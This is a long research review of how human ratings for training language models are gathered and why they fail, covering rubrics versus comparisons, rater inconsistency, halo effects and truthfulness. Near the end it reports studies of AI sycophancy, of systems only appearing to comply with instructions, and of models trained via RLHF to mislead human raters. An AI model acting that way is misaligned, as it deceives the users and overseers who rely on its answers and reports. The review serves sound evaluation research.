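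Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the responses, each using only one method per task. Lawyers using the rubric scored three responses, one from each level, against points and deductions that legal experts had written for that task. Lawyers using comparison saw three such responses in pairs and had to pick the better one in each pair, with no ties allowed. They made 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices in total.

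Yang and colleagues measured success in two ways. First, they pooled all the judgements on each task to rank the three levels, using the Bradley–Terry formula for the choices and averages for the rubric scores. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this ranking and the intended one. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed, while random orders average 0. The second measure, the win rate, is the share of individual comparisons in which the higher-level response won or scored higher, with tied rubric scores counting as half a win.

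| | Overall comparison | Rubric score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Win rate | 66.9% | 54.2% | 50% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | |

Comparison did better on both measures, and the 95% confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero. It was also faster, even though a lawyer comparing documents has to consider two instead of one.

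The lead looks much larger on the first measure because pooling choices magnifies a modest tendency to choose correctly. Lawyers made about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice is independent and has a 67% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Collecting more rubric scores would not help in the same way, since their average would converge on the order the rubric produces, which may not match the intended one. A developer who collects only one choice per pair should expect a result closer to 66.9% than to 0.908.

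Two lawyers judging the same task and the same pair of levels favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, and a lawyer matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. Two independent judges who were each right 67% of the time would agree in about 56% of cases, so the lawyers seem to have shared little more than a slight preference for the higher level. However, they usually saw different versions of the responses, which would have lowered their agreement. On the 206 occasions when several lawyers scored the same response with a rubric, their agreement coefficient was 0.442, which Yang and colleagues call moderate. Only three comparisons had the same kind of overlap, so the study can't show which method is more reliable when lawyers judge identical responses.

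#### Why the rubrics did badly

Most of the rubric criteria did not distinguish responses at different levels. When Yang and colleagues compared points criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the higher-level response earned more points only 53% to 57% of the time, depending on the levels compared.

Deductions for faults explain little of this. Without them, the share of tasks on which the lawyers' average scores put "excellent" responses above "intermediate" ones rose only from 57% to 63%. Deductions mattered much more when GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, did the scoring. It gave higher-level responses more points but also deducted more from them, so the totals were almost equal even though the rubric had picked up the difference. Ignoring the deductions raised the same share from 37% to 83%.

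Yang and colleagues checked 84 items from five of the rubrics and found that 67 were relevant to one of the six properties, mostly completeness. A rubric with more items on judgement or nuance might have done better, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to the rubrics Harvey supplied.

The most experienced lawyers gained the least from comparison, which is evidence against the idea that it works by letting experts use knowledge they can't put into words. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level in 55.7% of their choices, five percentage points above their rubric result. Those with four to seven years' experience reached 74.3%, a lead of almost 19 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that comparison may be easier, which would explain why less experienced lawyers benefited too.

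#### How much of the result was length

In 99.3% of the original pairs, the higher-level response was also longer, so someone who knew nothing about law could have scored almost perfectly by always choosing the longer response.

To test this, Yang and colleagues kept the "excellent" responses and had the model rewrite the lower-level ones to be longer than the "excellent" ones. Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 choices between responses, in pairs that matched ones they had judged before. They had picked the "excellent" response 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but picked it 43.7% of the time when the lengths were reversed, so they now tended to prefer the response written to a lower standard.

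Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a remainder $Q$. If being longer helps a response exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changes, then

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

which gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. About two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was therefore associated with length. Between responses of equal length they would have chosen "excellent" about 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% that rubric scoring achieved on the full set. The estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the share left after removing length runs from about 6% to 57%, and Yang and colleagues did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

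Raters may have good reason to prefer longer responses. A longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten responses may have gained useful analysis when they were lengthened. But Kirk and colleagues had warned that raters asked a broad question may use length as a shortcut, and this experiment can't rule that out. That shortcut may also explain some of the time saved.

The prompts also raised or lowered all six properties together, whereas real responses are good in some respects and poor in others. A follow-up with mixed levels found a similar gap between the methods (win rates of 58% and 45%), but it used GPT-5.4 as its only judge. Yang and colleagues trained no models on either kind of judgement, so their results apply only to evaluation.

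### Overall or by criterion, comparison or score

JudgmentBench also changes two things at once. The lawyers who compared responses were judging them as a whole, and the lawyers who gave scores were working through a list. Whether to ask about the whole response or one criterion is a separate decision from whether to ask for a choice or a score, which makes four combinations:

| | Choose between two responses | Score one response |
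|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | "Which answer is better?" (Chatbot Arena; JudgmentBench comparisons) | "How good is this answer, from 1 to 10?" (Ziegler and colleagues' early ratings) |
| **By criterion** | "Which answer is more harmful?" (Bai and colleagues) | "Does the answer list the closing date? One point." (JudgmentBench rubrics) |

Yang and colleagues compared overall judgements made as choices with separate judgements made as scores. Their result could mean that overall judgements are better than separate ones, that choices are better than scores, or both.

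Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected both scores and pairwise comparisons, for overall quality and for narrower criteria. They recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, to judge 150 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each specialist scored the 50 paintings in one genre from 1 to 5 on every dimension. After a two-day break, each specialist compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same dimensions, with ties allowed.

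The specialists agreed with one another more when they compared. Zhao and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings. Averaged over the 15 combinations of genre and dimension, it was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Comparison led in 14 of the 15, with a negligible reversal for brush technique in figure painting. A second analysis, using a different reference, put comparison ahead in all 15 and gave a gap for each dimension:

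| Dimension | Lead of comparison over scores (Kendall's W) |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.275 |
| Artistic conception | 0.258 |
| Composition | 0.206 |
| Brush technique | 0.194 |
| Colour | 0.181 |

Comparison helped most with the broadest question, but it also helped with every narrow one, because the specialists used the scoring scale differently, much like the strict and lenient raters of the vitamin C answers. One specialist's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across specialists.

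Supporters of separate criteria can therefore accept everything Thurstone's followers say about comparison. They can ask raters which answer is more truthful, then which is kinder, and record a choice each time. Zhao and colleagues themselves split the judgement into dimensions because experts who give a single overall score may weight technique and mood differently, and this difference in weights looks like disagreement about quality.

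The size of the lead needs some caution. Each painting appeared in about 24 of a specialist's comparisons but received only one score per dimension, so averaging would have made the comparison rankings steadier in any case, as it does with multiple marking. In a fairer check, Zhao and colleagues converted the scores into the choices they implied for the same 612 pairs. Agreement beyond chance was 0.373 for the real choices and 0.306 for the implied ones, and the real choices led in 12 of the 15 combinations. However, the specialists gave all their scores first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. The study also mainly measures consistency, which doesn't show that the specialists were right.

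It also complicates the claim that comparing takes little time. The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the scores took 7. The median comparison took only 21 to 28 seconds, depending on the specialist, but 50 paintings need many comparisons and only 50 rounds of scoring. The difference matters less for reward models, which usually train on pairs. Specialists also answered all five questions about a pair in that time, so asking about several criteria need not multiply the time required. That may not hold for text, since a rater can take in a painting at a glance but might have to look up whether an answer is true.

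Comparisons can't fully replace scores, because choosing the better of two paintings doesn't show whether both are poor. Zhao and colleagues therefore used paintings whose scores the specialists agreed on most closely as reference points for levels 2, 3 and 4 of their five-point scale.

### Whether a list can ever be complete

Comparing one criterion at a time answers the argument from Thurstone but not the one from Sadler, because a merit that isn't on the list still goes unrecorded. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, accepts part of Sadler's point. It distinguishes failures that better engineering could fix from those that would remain however much a rubric was refined, and treats JudgmentBench as an example of the second kind. That interpretation goes further than the evidence supports, because the rubrics concentrated on completeness, most of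 the lawyers' advantage was associated with length, and nobody in the study tried to improve the rubrics and test them again.

*Rubricon* (2026) describes one way to repair an incomplete rubric. A language model writes a response that satisfies the existing rubric, and a reviewer lists what the response still lacks. The model then turns the valid omissions into new criteria that a judge can mark as met or not met. A developer can repeat the process until reviewers stop finding gaps.

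However, the reviewer has to look at the whole response to notice what is missing, and Sadler says lists can't replace that ability. The instructions also tell the model to add a point only if an expert would call any response without it incomplete, whatever valid approach it took. This rule prevents the rubric from penalizing good responses that take another approach. It also excludes merits specific to one response, such as answer D's explanation of why people believe in vitamin C. Nobody would call A incomplete for leaving that out, but a reader might still prefer D.

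Tests of automated judges give limited support to keeping one overall judgement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CSPF*, measured how often three existing reward models and two rubric-based judges agreed with human choices. On one collection of human preferences, the reward models matched 55% to 60% of the choices and the rubric judges about 54%. On votes from Chatbot Arena, both rubric judges beat two of the three reward models. The test favours the overall approach because it scored every system against overall human choices. If people were choosing longer or more flattering answers, a judge that ignored length and flattery would score worse.

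Raters can also combine the two approaches. Sadler notes that some of his objections don't apply when an examiner judges each criterion separately and then decides the final grade by a fresh judgement instead of a formula. The separate judgements may still suffer from the halo effect, in which a general impression influences each of them. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to guide an overall comparison instead of adding up its points. Stiennon and colleagues did something close to this when they gave raters six dimensions of a good summary and asked them to choose the best summary. A rater working that way could choose D over A for its extra sentence, but the developer would learn the reason only if the rater wrote it down.

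## The case for testing what a rating measures before training on it

Splitting "quality" into narrower criteria helps only if raters judge those criteria as the developer intended. A rater may trust an answer because it sounds confident, or may take "truthful" to mean something else, and the result is still recorded as a truthfulness rating. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should find out what their ratings measure before choosing between overall and separate ones.

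Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this argument about human feedback in general. Standard practice assumes that raters have preferences about responses, that the rating task captures them, and that combining many ratings recovers the truth when raters disagree. Other researchers, including Siththaranjan and colleagues, have studied what goes wrong when developers combine ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether the raters had preferences in the first place. They accept that raters probably do when one response is clearly better than another, but are more worried about questions of value, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

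### How a rating can fail to express a preference

A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people asked the same question months apart gave almost random answers on several political issues. Later research suggested that people answer without an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A rater who has to choose between two equally good greetings is in a similar position.

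A *constructed preference* is a judgement someone forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. People make different choices about a treatment when its "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. The same person may also choose one option in a direct comparison and then give the other a higher score.

*Measurement non-invariance* occurs when one question measures different things in different people. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Suppose these raters must choose the more helpful of two answers: B, which is polite but false, and C, which is accurate but insulting. The first rater, who knows the facts, picks C and the second picks B, even though they might agree completely that C is more informative and B is kinder.

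These problems need different remedies. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes, ask better questions when people are constructing preferences, and rewrite a criterion that people interpret differently. If raters understand the question the same way but disagree because their values differ, a developer may want to preserve the disagreement. A standard reward model can't distinguish between these cases.

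One objection is that inconsistent choices can still carry information. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be reasonable. But that person would make the same choice on two occasions only $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time, compared with 50% for someone guessing. A consistency test can therefore fail to distinguish a weak preference from no preference.

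### Testing raters against themselves

If a rating expresses a stable preference, the same person should give a similar rating to the same response next week. Ghafouri and colleagues checked two public datasets for this kind of consistency. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the models' responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. For each person, the researchers used a program that estimates similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of such differences.

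By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. In an appendix, 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent under the same similarity threshold, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not reconcile the two results. The responses were also identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, so in the other 71 the raters may have correctly given different scores to responses of different quality.

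The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same response from the same model. The researchers read each case and judged what had probably happened:

| Likely explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
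| Mistake in doing the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

These labels are interpretations. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about them, but a careless movement of the slider would look the same. They also selected only inconsistent cases, so the 44 cases don't show how common the problem is. Not all the non-attitudes involved small talk. One person rated the same accurate answer about burying a geocache at 89 on one occasion and 15 on another.

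PluriHarms is more relevant to separate ratings, because its raters judged a single named property. Its 673 observations came from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers thought that three of the pairs made the same request in different words, but the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 observations on those pairs. The figure was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% for two requests about overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor. One person rated the reactor requests 100 and 0. In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be worse, but raters scored it at least 15 points lower than the other in 7.9% of the 392 observations.

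A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse. Someone else might reasonably see a difference between the reactor requests, since one asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms" and the other asks how to maximise power output. That difference wouldn't explain a gap of 100 points, but it might explain some of the smaller gaps.

The results also give some support to narrower criteria. The typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs in PRISM, which asked for an overall score, and on 37% in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues think part of this difference may be real, because an overall score involves more considerations. But the datasets differ in many other ways, including whether people judged responses or prompts.

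#### Whether inconsistent raters change the result

Random inconsistency would mostly average out over enough raters. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in PluriHarms has a direction. They sorted its prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{Inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of prompts, same rater}}$$

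They then split the raters at the median consistency. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. They also simulated panels of five raters voting on whether each prompt scored above 50, and report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The abstract describes the 13 points as the change in average ratings after filtering, but the analysis gives it as the gap between the two halves. In that case, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points, because the average for all raters lies midway between those of two equal halves. The appendix lists 17 prompts with reversed verdicts when only consistent raters vote and 11 when only inconsistent ones do, but it doesn't show how these produce 18.6%. It also doesn't compare these results with removing half the raters at random, which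 would reverse some close votes too.

The ratio may also count careful distinctions between prompts as inconsistency. Suppose the prompts on drugs include a request for how to avoid an overdose and another for how to poison someone. A rater who scores them 5 and 95 has a high variance within the theme, while a rater who scores both 95 has none. The formula treats the second rater as more consistent, although the first paid closer attention to the requests. The link between consistency and strictness could arise partly because some people react to the topic and others to the particular request. Filtering would then remove the raters who better distinguish between requests.

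### What repeated questions cannot detect

Repeating a question can't reveal a rater who misreads it the same way every time. The two raters who disagreed about answers B and C could make the same choices a month later, and at least one would still be judging something other than what the developer meant by "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have this limit. A harm rating could be perfectly repeatable but measure how alarming the vocabulary is rather than harm.

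Agreement between raters can't reveal the misreading either if the instructions caused it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had people classify television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting high agreement and achieved it, but their system put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

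To find a shared or consistent misreading, a developer has to learn how raters understand the criterion. The developer can interview raters about how they reached a judgement, or use a statistical method called differential item functioning to find questions that work differently across groups, even among people who are similar on the property being measured. The developer can also give raters responses with known properties, change something that should make no difference, and check whether the ratings change.

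### Testing ratings with controlled responses

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used this approach on both overall scores and narrow criteria. The language models they tested are now well out of date, but the main findings are about the people who judged them.

They collected 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions. Four models had written most of them, and the rest were human-written reference texts. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error:

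- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims to opinions or abilities that a chatbot doesn't have
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresentation of information in the request
- self-contradiction

A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. When people who had just checked for errors also gave an overall score, their scores followed the listed errors more closely than the separate group's did.

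The researchers then used lasso regression to estimate how much each error lowered the overall score. This method sets an error's weight to zero if the error adds too little to the prediction. Six of the ten errors kept some weight. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresentation of the request had much smaller ones. The four errors with no weight were also the rarest, so the result doesn't mean that people are indifferent to harmful content or bad grammar.

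On a sample that several people judged, agreement after correcting for chance ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusal, because a refusal is easier to spot than a factual error. Random mistakes in labelling factual errors also tend to reduce their weight in the regression, so people may have cared more about these errors than the weights suggest.

#### Mismatched responses

Hosking and colleagues also paired ordinary responses with responses to a different request. A correct recipe for sloe gin is still factually correct when it appears under a question about mending a bicycle, even though it is irrelevant. The researchers told raters not to mark correct but irrelevant information as a factual error, and to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

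Raters gave the mismatched response a lower rating in more than 97% of the pairs, so they were paying attention. They correctly marked these responses as less relevant and no more repetitive. But they also marked them as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the request. Their judgments of factual accuracy partly reflected how poorly the response fit the request.

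#### Confident wording

A further experiment varied the tone of the responses. Hidden instructions told models to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language, and a fifth set had no such instruction. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 responses, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves for comparison. Excluding refusals, the two groups reported factual errors at very different rates:

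| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers were asked a specific question, whether the response was factually incorrect, and were allowed to look things up. They still reported the fewest errors in assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. A developer who used the crowdworkers' labels would conclude that assertive writing was the most accurate, and training would reward it.

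The researchers' own labels are imperfect, since the researchers knew what the experiment was about. The 300 responses covered five styles, with only about 60 per style, so a few different labels would noticeably change the percentages. Cautious responses were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, the crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive responses that small corrections would be unlikely to remove the pattern.

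Complex language had less effect. Crowdworkers found factual errors at similar rates in simple and complex responses (5.1% and 4.4%), while the researchers found them less often in complex responses (18.6%) than in simple ones (25.0%).

More assertive responses also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Better responses may sound more confident, so this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. They treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

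### The halo effect and its cost

Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of a response and let it influence their answers about each error. The psychologist Thorndike (1920) described the same habit in ratings of people and called it a "halo". In the army, superiors rated officers on physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character, with emphatic instructions to judge each quality independently. Their ratings still reflected a general feeling that an officer was rather good or rather inferior.

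The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives some of Thorndike's figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. Saal (1980) describes high correlations between supposedly different properties as the typical result of a halo. Such correlations don't prove there is a halo, because the properties may really go together, as when an intelligent cadet also leads well. The mismatched responses are better evidence, because moving a response to a different request doesn't change whether what it says is true.

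A halo reduces the benefit of collecting several ratings. Suppose a developer averages $K$ ratings of a response, each with an error of variance $s^2$, and suppose the errors of any two ratings have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average has $K$ terms from the individual errors and $K(K-1)$ terms from pairs of them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{Ks^2 + K(K-1)rs^2}{K^2} = \frac{s^2\,(1 + (K-1)r)}{K}$$

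If the errors are independent ($r = 0$), averaging four ratings cuts the error variance to 0.25 of a single rating's. If $r = 0.6$, it cuts the variance only to $(1 + 3 \times 0.6)/4 = 0.70$, about the same reduction as averaging 1.4 independent ratings.

Each error has a shared part, the halo, with variance $0.6s^2$, and a part specific to that rating, with variance $0.4s^2$. Averaging four ratings divides the variance of the specific part by four, leaving $0.1s^2$, but doesn't affect the shared part. The total is $0.7s^2$, and no number of criteria could bring it below $0.6s^2$. In the vitamin C example, B's polished style might raise its ratings for truthfulness, completeness and usefulness together. The developer would then seem to have three separate reasons to prefer B, though all three came largely from the same impression.

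The value of 0.6 is only an illustration. Thorndike's correlations are of similar size, but they are between ratings, so they reflect both real links between the qualities and errors in judging them. The formula uses the correlation between the errors alone, which a developer can estimate only from responses whose true properties are known.

Separate ratings might still work better than one overall rating despite the halo effect, but this may depend on what people are judging. The US National Institutes of Health once refused to adopt separate ratings for research proposals on the grounds that nobody had compared the two methods using scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, designed two studies to make that comparison. The same objection applies to language models, because a method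 that works for rating army officers or job applicants may not work for checking whether a medical answer is true.

### Possible remedies

#### One criterion per rater

If one person judges only truthfulness and another only tone, neither judgment can influence the other. In *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022) studied this arrangement for tasks such as hiring and university admissions, comparing evaluators who judged every attribute of a few applicants with evaluators who judged fewer attributes of many. Specialising made evaluators better calibrated, meaning that their scores better reflected where an applicant stood in the whole pool, but its effect on bias was mixed. Judging every attribute was more efficient, partly because evaluators could stop early when an applicant was clearly unsuitable.

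Using a separate rater for each criterion may help less with language models. An admissions office can give one person the essays and another the grades, but someone judging truthfulness has to read the whole response, including its tone. A confident style could mislead every truthfulness rater in the same way, even those who judge nothing else. With four specialists, each response also has to be read four times instead of once.

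#### Repeated and reworded items

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that the rater doesn't remember the first answer. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 job. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, which should usually reveal someone who is answering at random but leaves a lot of uncertainty about individual raters. With 20 repeated choices between two responses, a person who guesses will match at least 14 of their earlier answers about 6% of the time. A person with the 75% preference described earlier would match an average of 12.5, only a few more than the guesser's 10.

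Developers can test whether a judgement depends on a question's phrasing by showing differently worded versions to different groups of raters. This requires extra writing but few or no extra ratings. The hard part is finding versions that mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues reject "accurate" and "accurate and complete" as a pair because the second adds a criterion. They accept "harmful" and "dangerous" as a pair for rating prompts, which is more debatable because an insult can be harmful without being dangerous.

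Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of raters' inconsistency, so developers can't avoid it by selecting raters by those traits. Developers could drop the least consistent raters or give their answers less weight, but Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether either would improve a reward model.

Removing raters also risks removing legitimate opinions. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should preserve disagreement because it reflects the variety of human values. They cite an analysis led by M. J. Zhang of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed about more than 30% of the examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors. Developers can preserve disagreement and still use the tests of consistency as long as they keep every individual rating, because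 they can then test different rules for weighting raters without permanently discarding anyone's answers.

#### Clearer questions and trained raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend some of the changes that supporters of separate criteria want. They would replace "high quality" with more specific terms such as "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written", give examples, and let raters say that they are unsure. But they object to assuming that these changes have worked.

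Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions and trained, knowledgeable raters could reduce the problems they found, but they didn't test this. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds and small pilot studies, in which researchers look at why raters disagree and decide whether the question needs changing. They also warn against defining vague ideas too rigidly, because raters may then follow the rules instead of using their own understanding, as happened with the television programmes.

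A developer can check whether training raters has worked by repeating the test of assertive wording on them. The raters would judge responses with known factual errors, half worded cautiously and half confidently. If they still missed more errors in the confident responses, the training would not have fixed the problem, even if they now agreed with one another more often.

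## Whether people can rate truthfulness reliably

If any single criterion is easier to rate than overall quality, it should be truthfulness. People can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is too blunt, but whether vitamin C halves the number of colds they catch is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on what they would like to hear. When two raters disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong, and a developer with enough time can usually find out which.

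A separate truthfulness rating only helps if raters answer the question the developer had in mind, but people can read "Is this truthful?" in at least four ways.

### Truth, support, plausibility and honesty

A rater could judge whether a claim is true, whether the source shown with it supports it, whether it sounds plausible, or whether the model believes it (honesty). These judgments differ for answer B. Its claim that a supplement halves the number of colds is false, but if the source shown is a supplement seller's web page that says the same thing, the source supports it. The claim is also plausible to anyone who has heard that vitamin C is good for the immune system. The rater can't tell whether the model believes it, because the text doesn't show whether the model would have answered differently if the question had been worded differently.

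Three other cases are harder to rate. One is a disputed claim, such as that raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Another is a forecast, such as that the economy will be in recession a year from now. The third is a reply to the vitamin C question that contains only true statements: "Vitamin C helps the immune system work, and people who take it regularly may have slightly shorter colds." A reader would take that as a yes, because it leaves out that most people who take vitamin C catch as many colds as anyone else.

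| | True? | Supported by the source? | Plausible? | Believed by the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer B | No | By a seller's page, but not by good trials | To many people | The text doesn't show |
| Disputed claim | Economists disagree | By some studies and not others | Depends on the rater's politics | The model may have no settled view |
| Forecast | Nobody knows yet | The rater can check what the source predicts | The rater can compare it with past recessions | The model may sound surer than it is |
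| Misleading answer | Each statement is, but the impression isn't | Yes, statement by statement | Yes | Possibly every word |

A rater who has to mark the minimum wage claim true or false must take a side in a dispute among economists. A rater asked whether a particular study supports the claim can check the study. Even waiting a year may not show whether the forecast was right, because a model that gives a 30% chance of recession isn't necessarily wrong if one happens. A developer would need many such forecasts to see whether about 30% of the predicted events happened. Each statement in the misleading answer passes a check on its own, so the rater has to judge the whole reply against what the user asked.

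Honesty is the hardest of the four to rate, because a rater sees only the text, not what the model knows. Researchers can learn more by questioning the same model in different ways. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15 famous poems that several AI assistants could attribute correctly, then asked the assistants to analyse each poem in prompts that named the wrong poet, such as Sylvia Plath for John Donne's "Song". The assistants often repeated the mistake without correcting it. A rater who knew the poem could have marked such a response false, but only the earlier question showed that the model could name the right poet.

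In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 pairs of sessions and judged from the text alone whether an AI system had complied with its instructions or only appeared to. Their agreement coefficient was 0.130, where 0 is the level expected by chance, and a majority vote identified none of the 15 responses that had complied. The study was small and the task was deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't show how well people would judge ordinary responses.

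### What people mean when they ask for truth

Users want truthful answers. The PRISM project asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 729 people (49%), followed by a helpful and friendly manner (23%). The researchers counted honesty separately, and only 140 people (9%) mentioned it.

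Most of the 729 people simply used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more meant different things. Some wanted the system to gather information from all sides and let them make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking. A few asked for knowledge even if unpopular, or told the system to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge". Many also wanted the system to admit when it was unsure.

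These ideas would lead to different ratings of the same response. Suppose an answer on the minimum wage gives only the view that most economists hold. A rater who equates truth with expert consensus would approve, while one who wants every side presented would call the answer slanted, even if both raters agreed about every fact in it. But most of these ideas lead to the same answer to the vitamin C question. Different ideas of truth therefore matter most when the evidence is mixed or people distrust the experts.

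The survey can't show how common such conflicts are, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale didn't count how many people held each view. People wrote down whatever came to mind first, so the other 51% may have taken accuracy for granted. The respondents were all English-speaking crowdworkers. A second researcher independently sorted a tenth of the replies, and agreement across all the values was only moderate (0.49), so the 49% is approximate.

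### Why raters fall back on plausibility

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in 50 of the PRISM conversations, allowing up to 30 minutes for each claim. Of the 12 responses that made factual claims, nine contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as numbers that were slightly off or invented book titles credited to real authors. In two cases, the user had chosen the response with the most mistakes.

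Users' prior knowledge made a large difference. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and took the accurate replies for propaganda. Fifty conversations are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show how hard it is to judge truthfulness. Most raters can't spend anywhere near half an hour on each claim, and few are experts in any given subject.

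A simple model shows what this does to the training signal. Suppose a rater successfully checks a claim with probability $c$. Otherwise the rater goes by how convincing it sounds and approves it with probability $q$. Then

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{true}) = c + (1-c)q, \qquad P(\text{approve} \mid \text{false}) = (1-c)q$$

If raters successfully check a fraction $c$ of claims, approval is exactly $c$ higher for a true claim than for an equally convincing false one. Raising a false claim's persuasiveness from $q$ to $q'$ raises its approval by $(1-c)(q'-q)$. If raters successfully check one claim in ten, correcting a false claim raises its approval by 10 percentage points, while leaving it false but raising its persuasiveness from 0.5 to 0.9 raises approval by $0.9 \times 0.4$, or 36 points. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who reported the fewest factual errors in the most assertive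 responses, seem to have judged in roughly this way.

Real raters don't simply check a claim or guess, and a true claim may be easier to make convincing than a false one. But the model shows that a developer can improve truthfulness ratings by helping raters check more claims, or by reducing how much persuasiveness affects their ratings when they don't check.

### Models that became more convincing without becoming more correct

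Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training leads models to exploit this weakness. They used two small models from 2023, one to answer questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens and the other to write programs. Both tasks had known correct answers. For each question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice.

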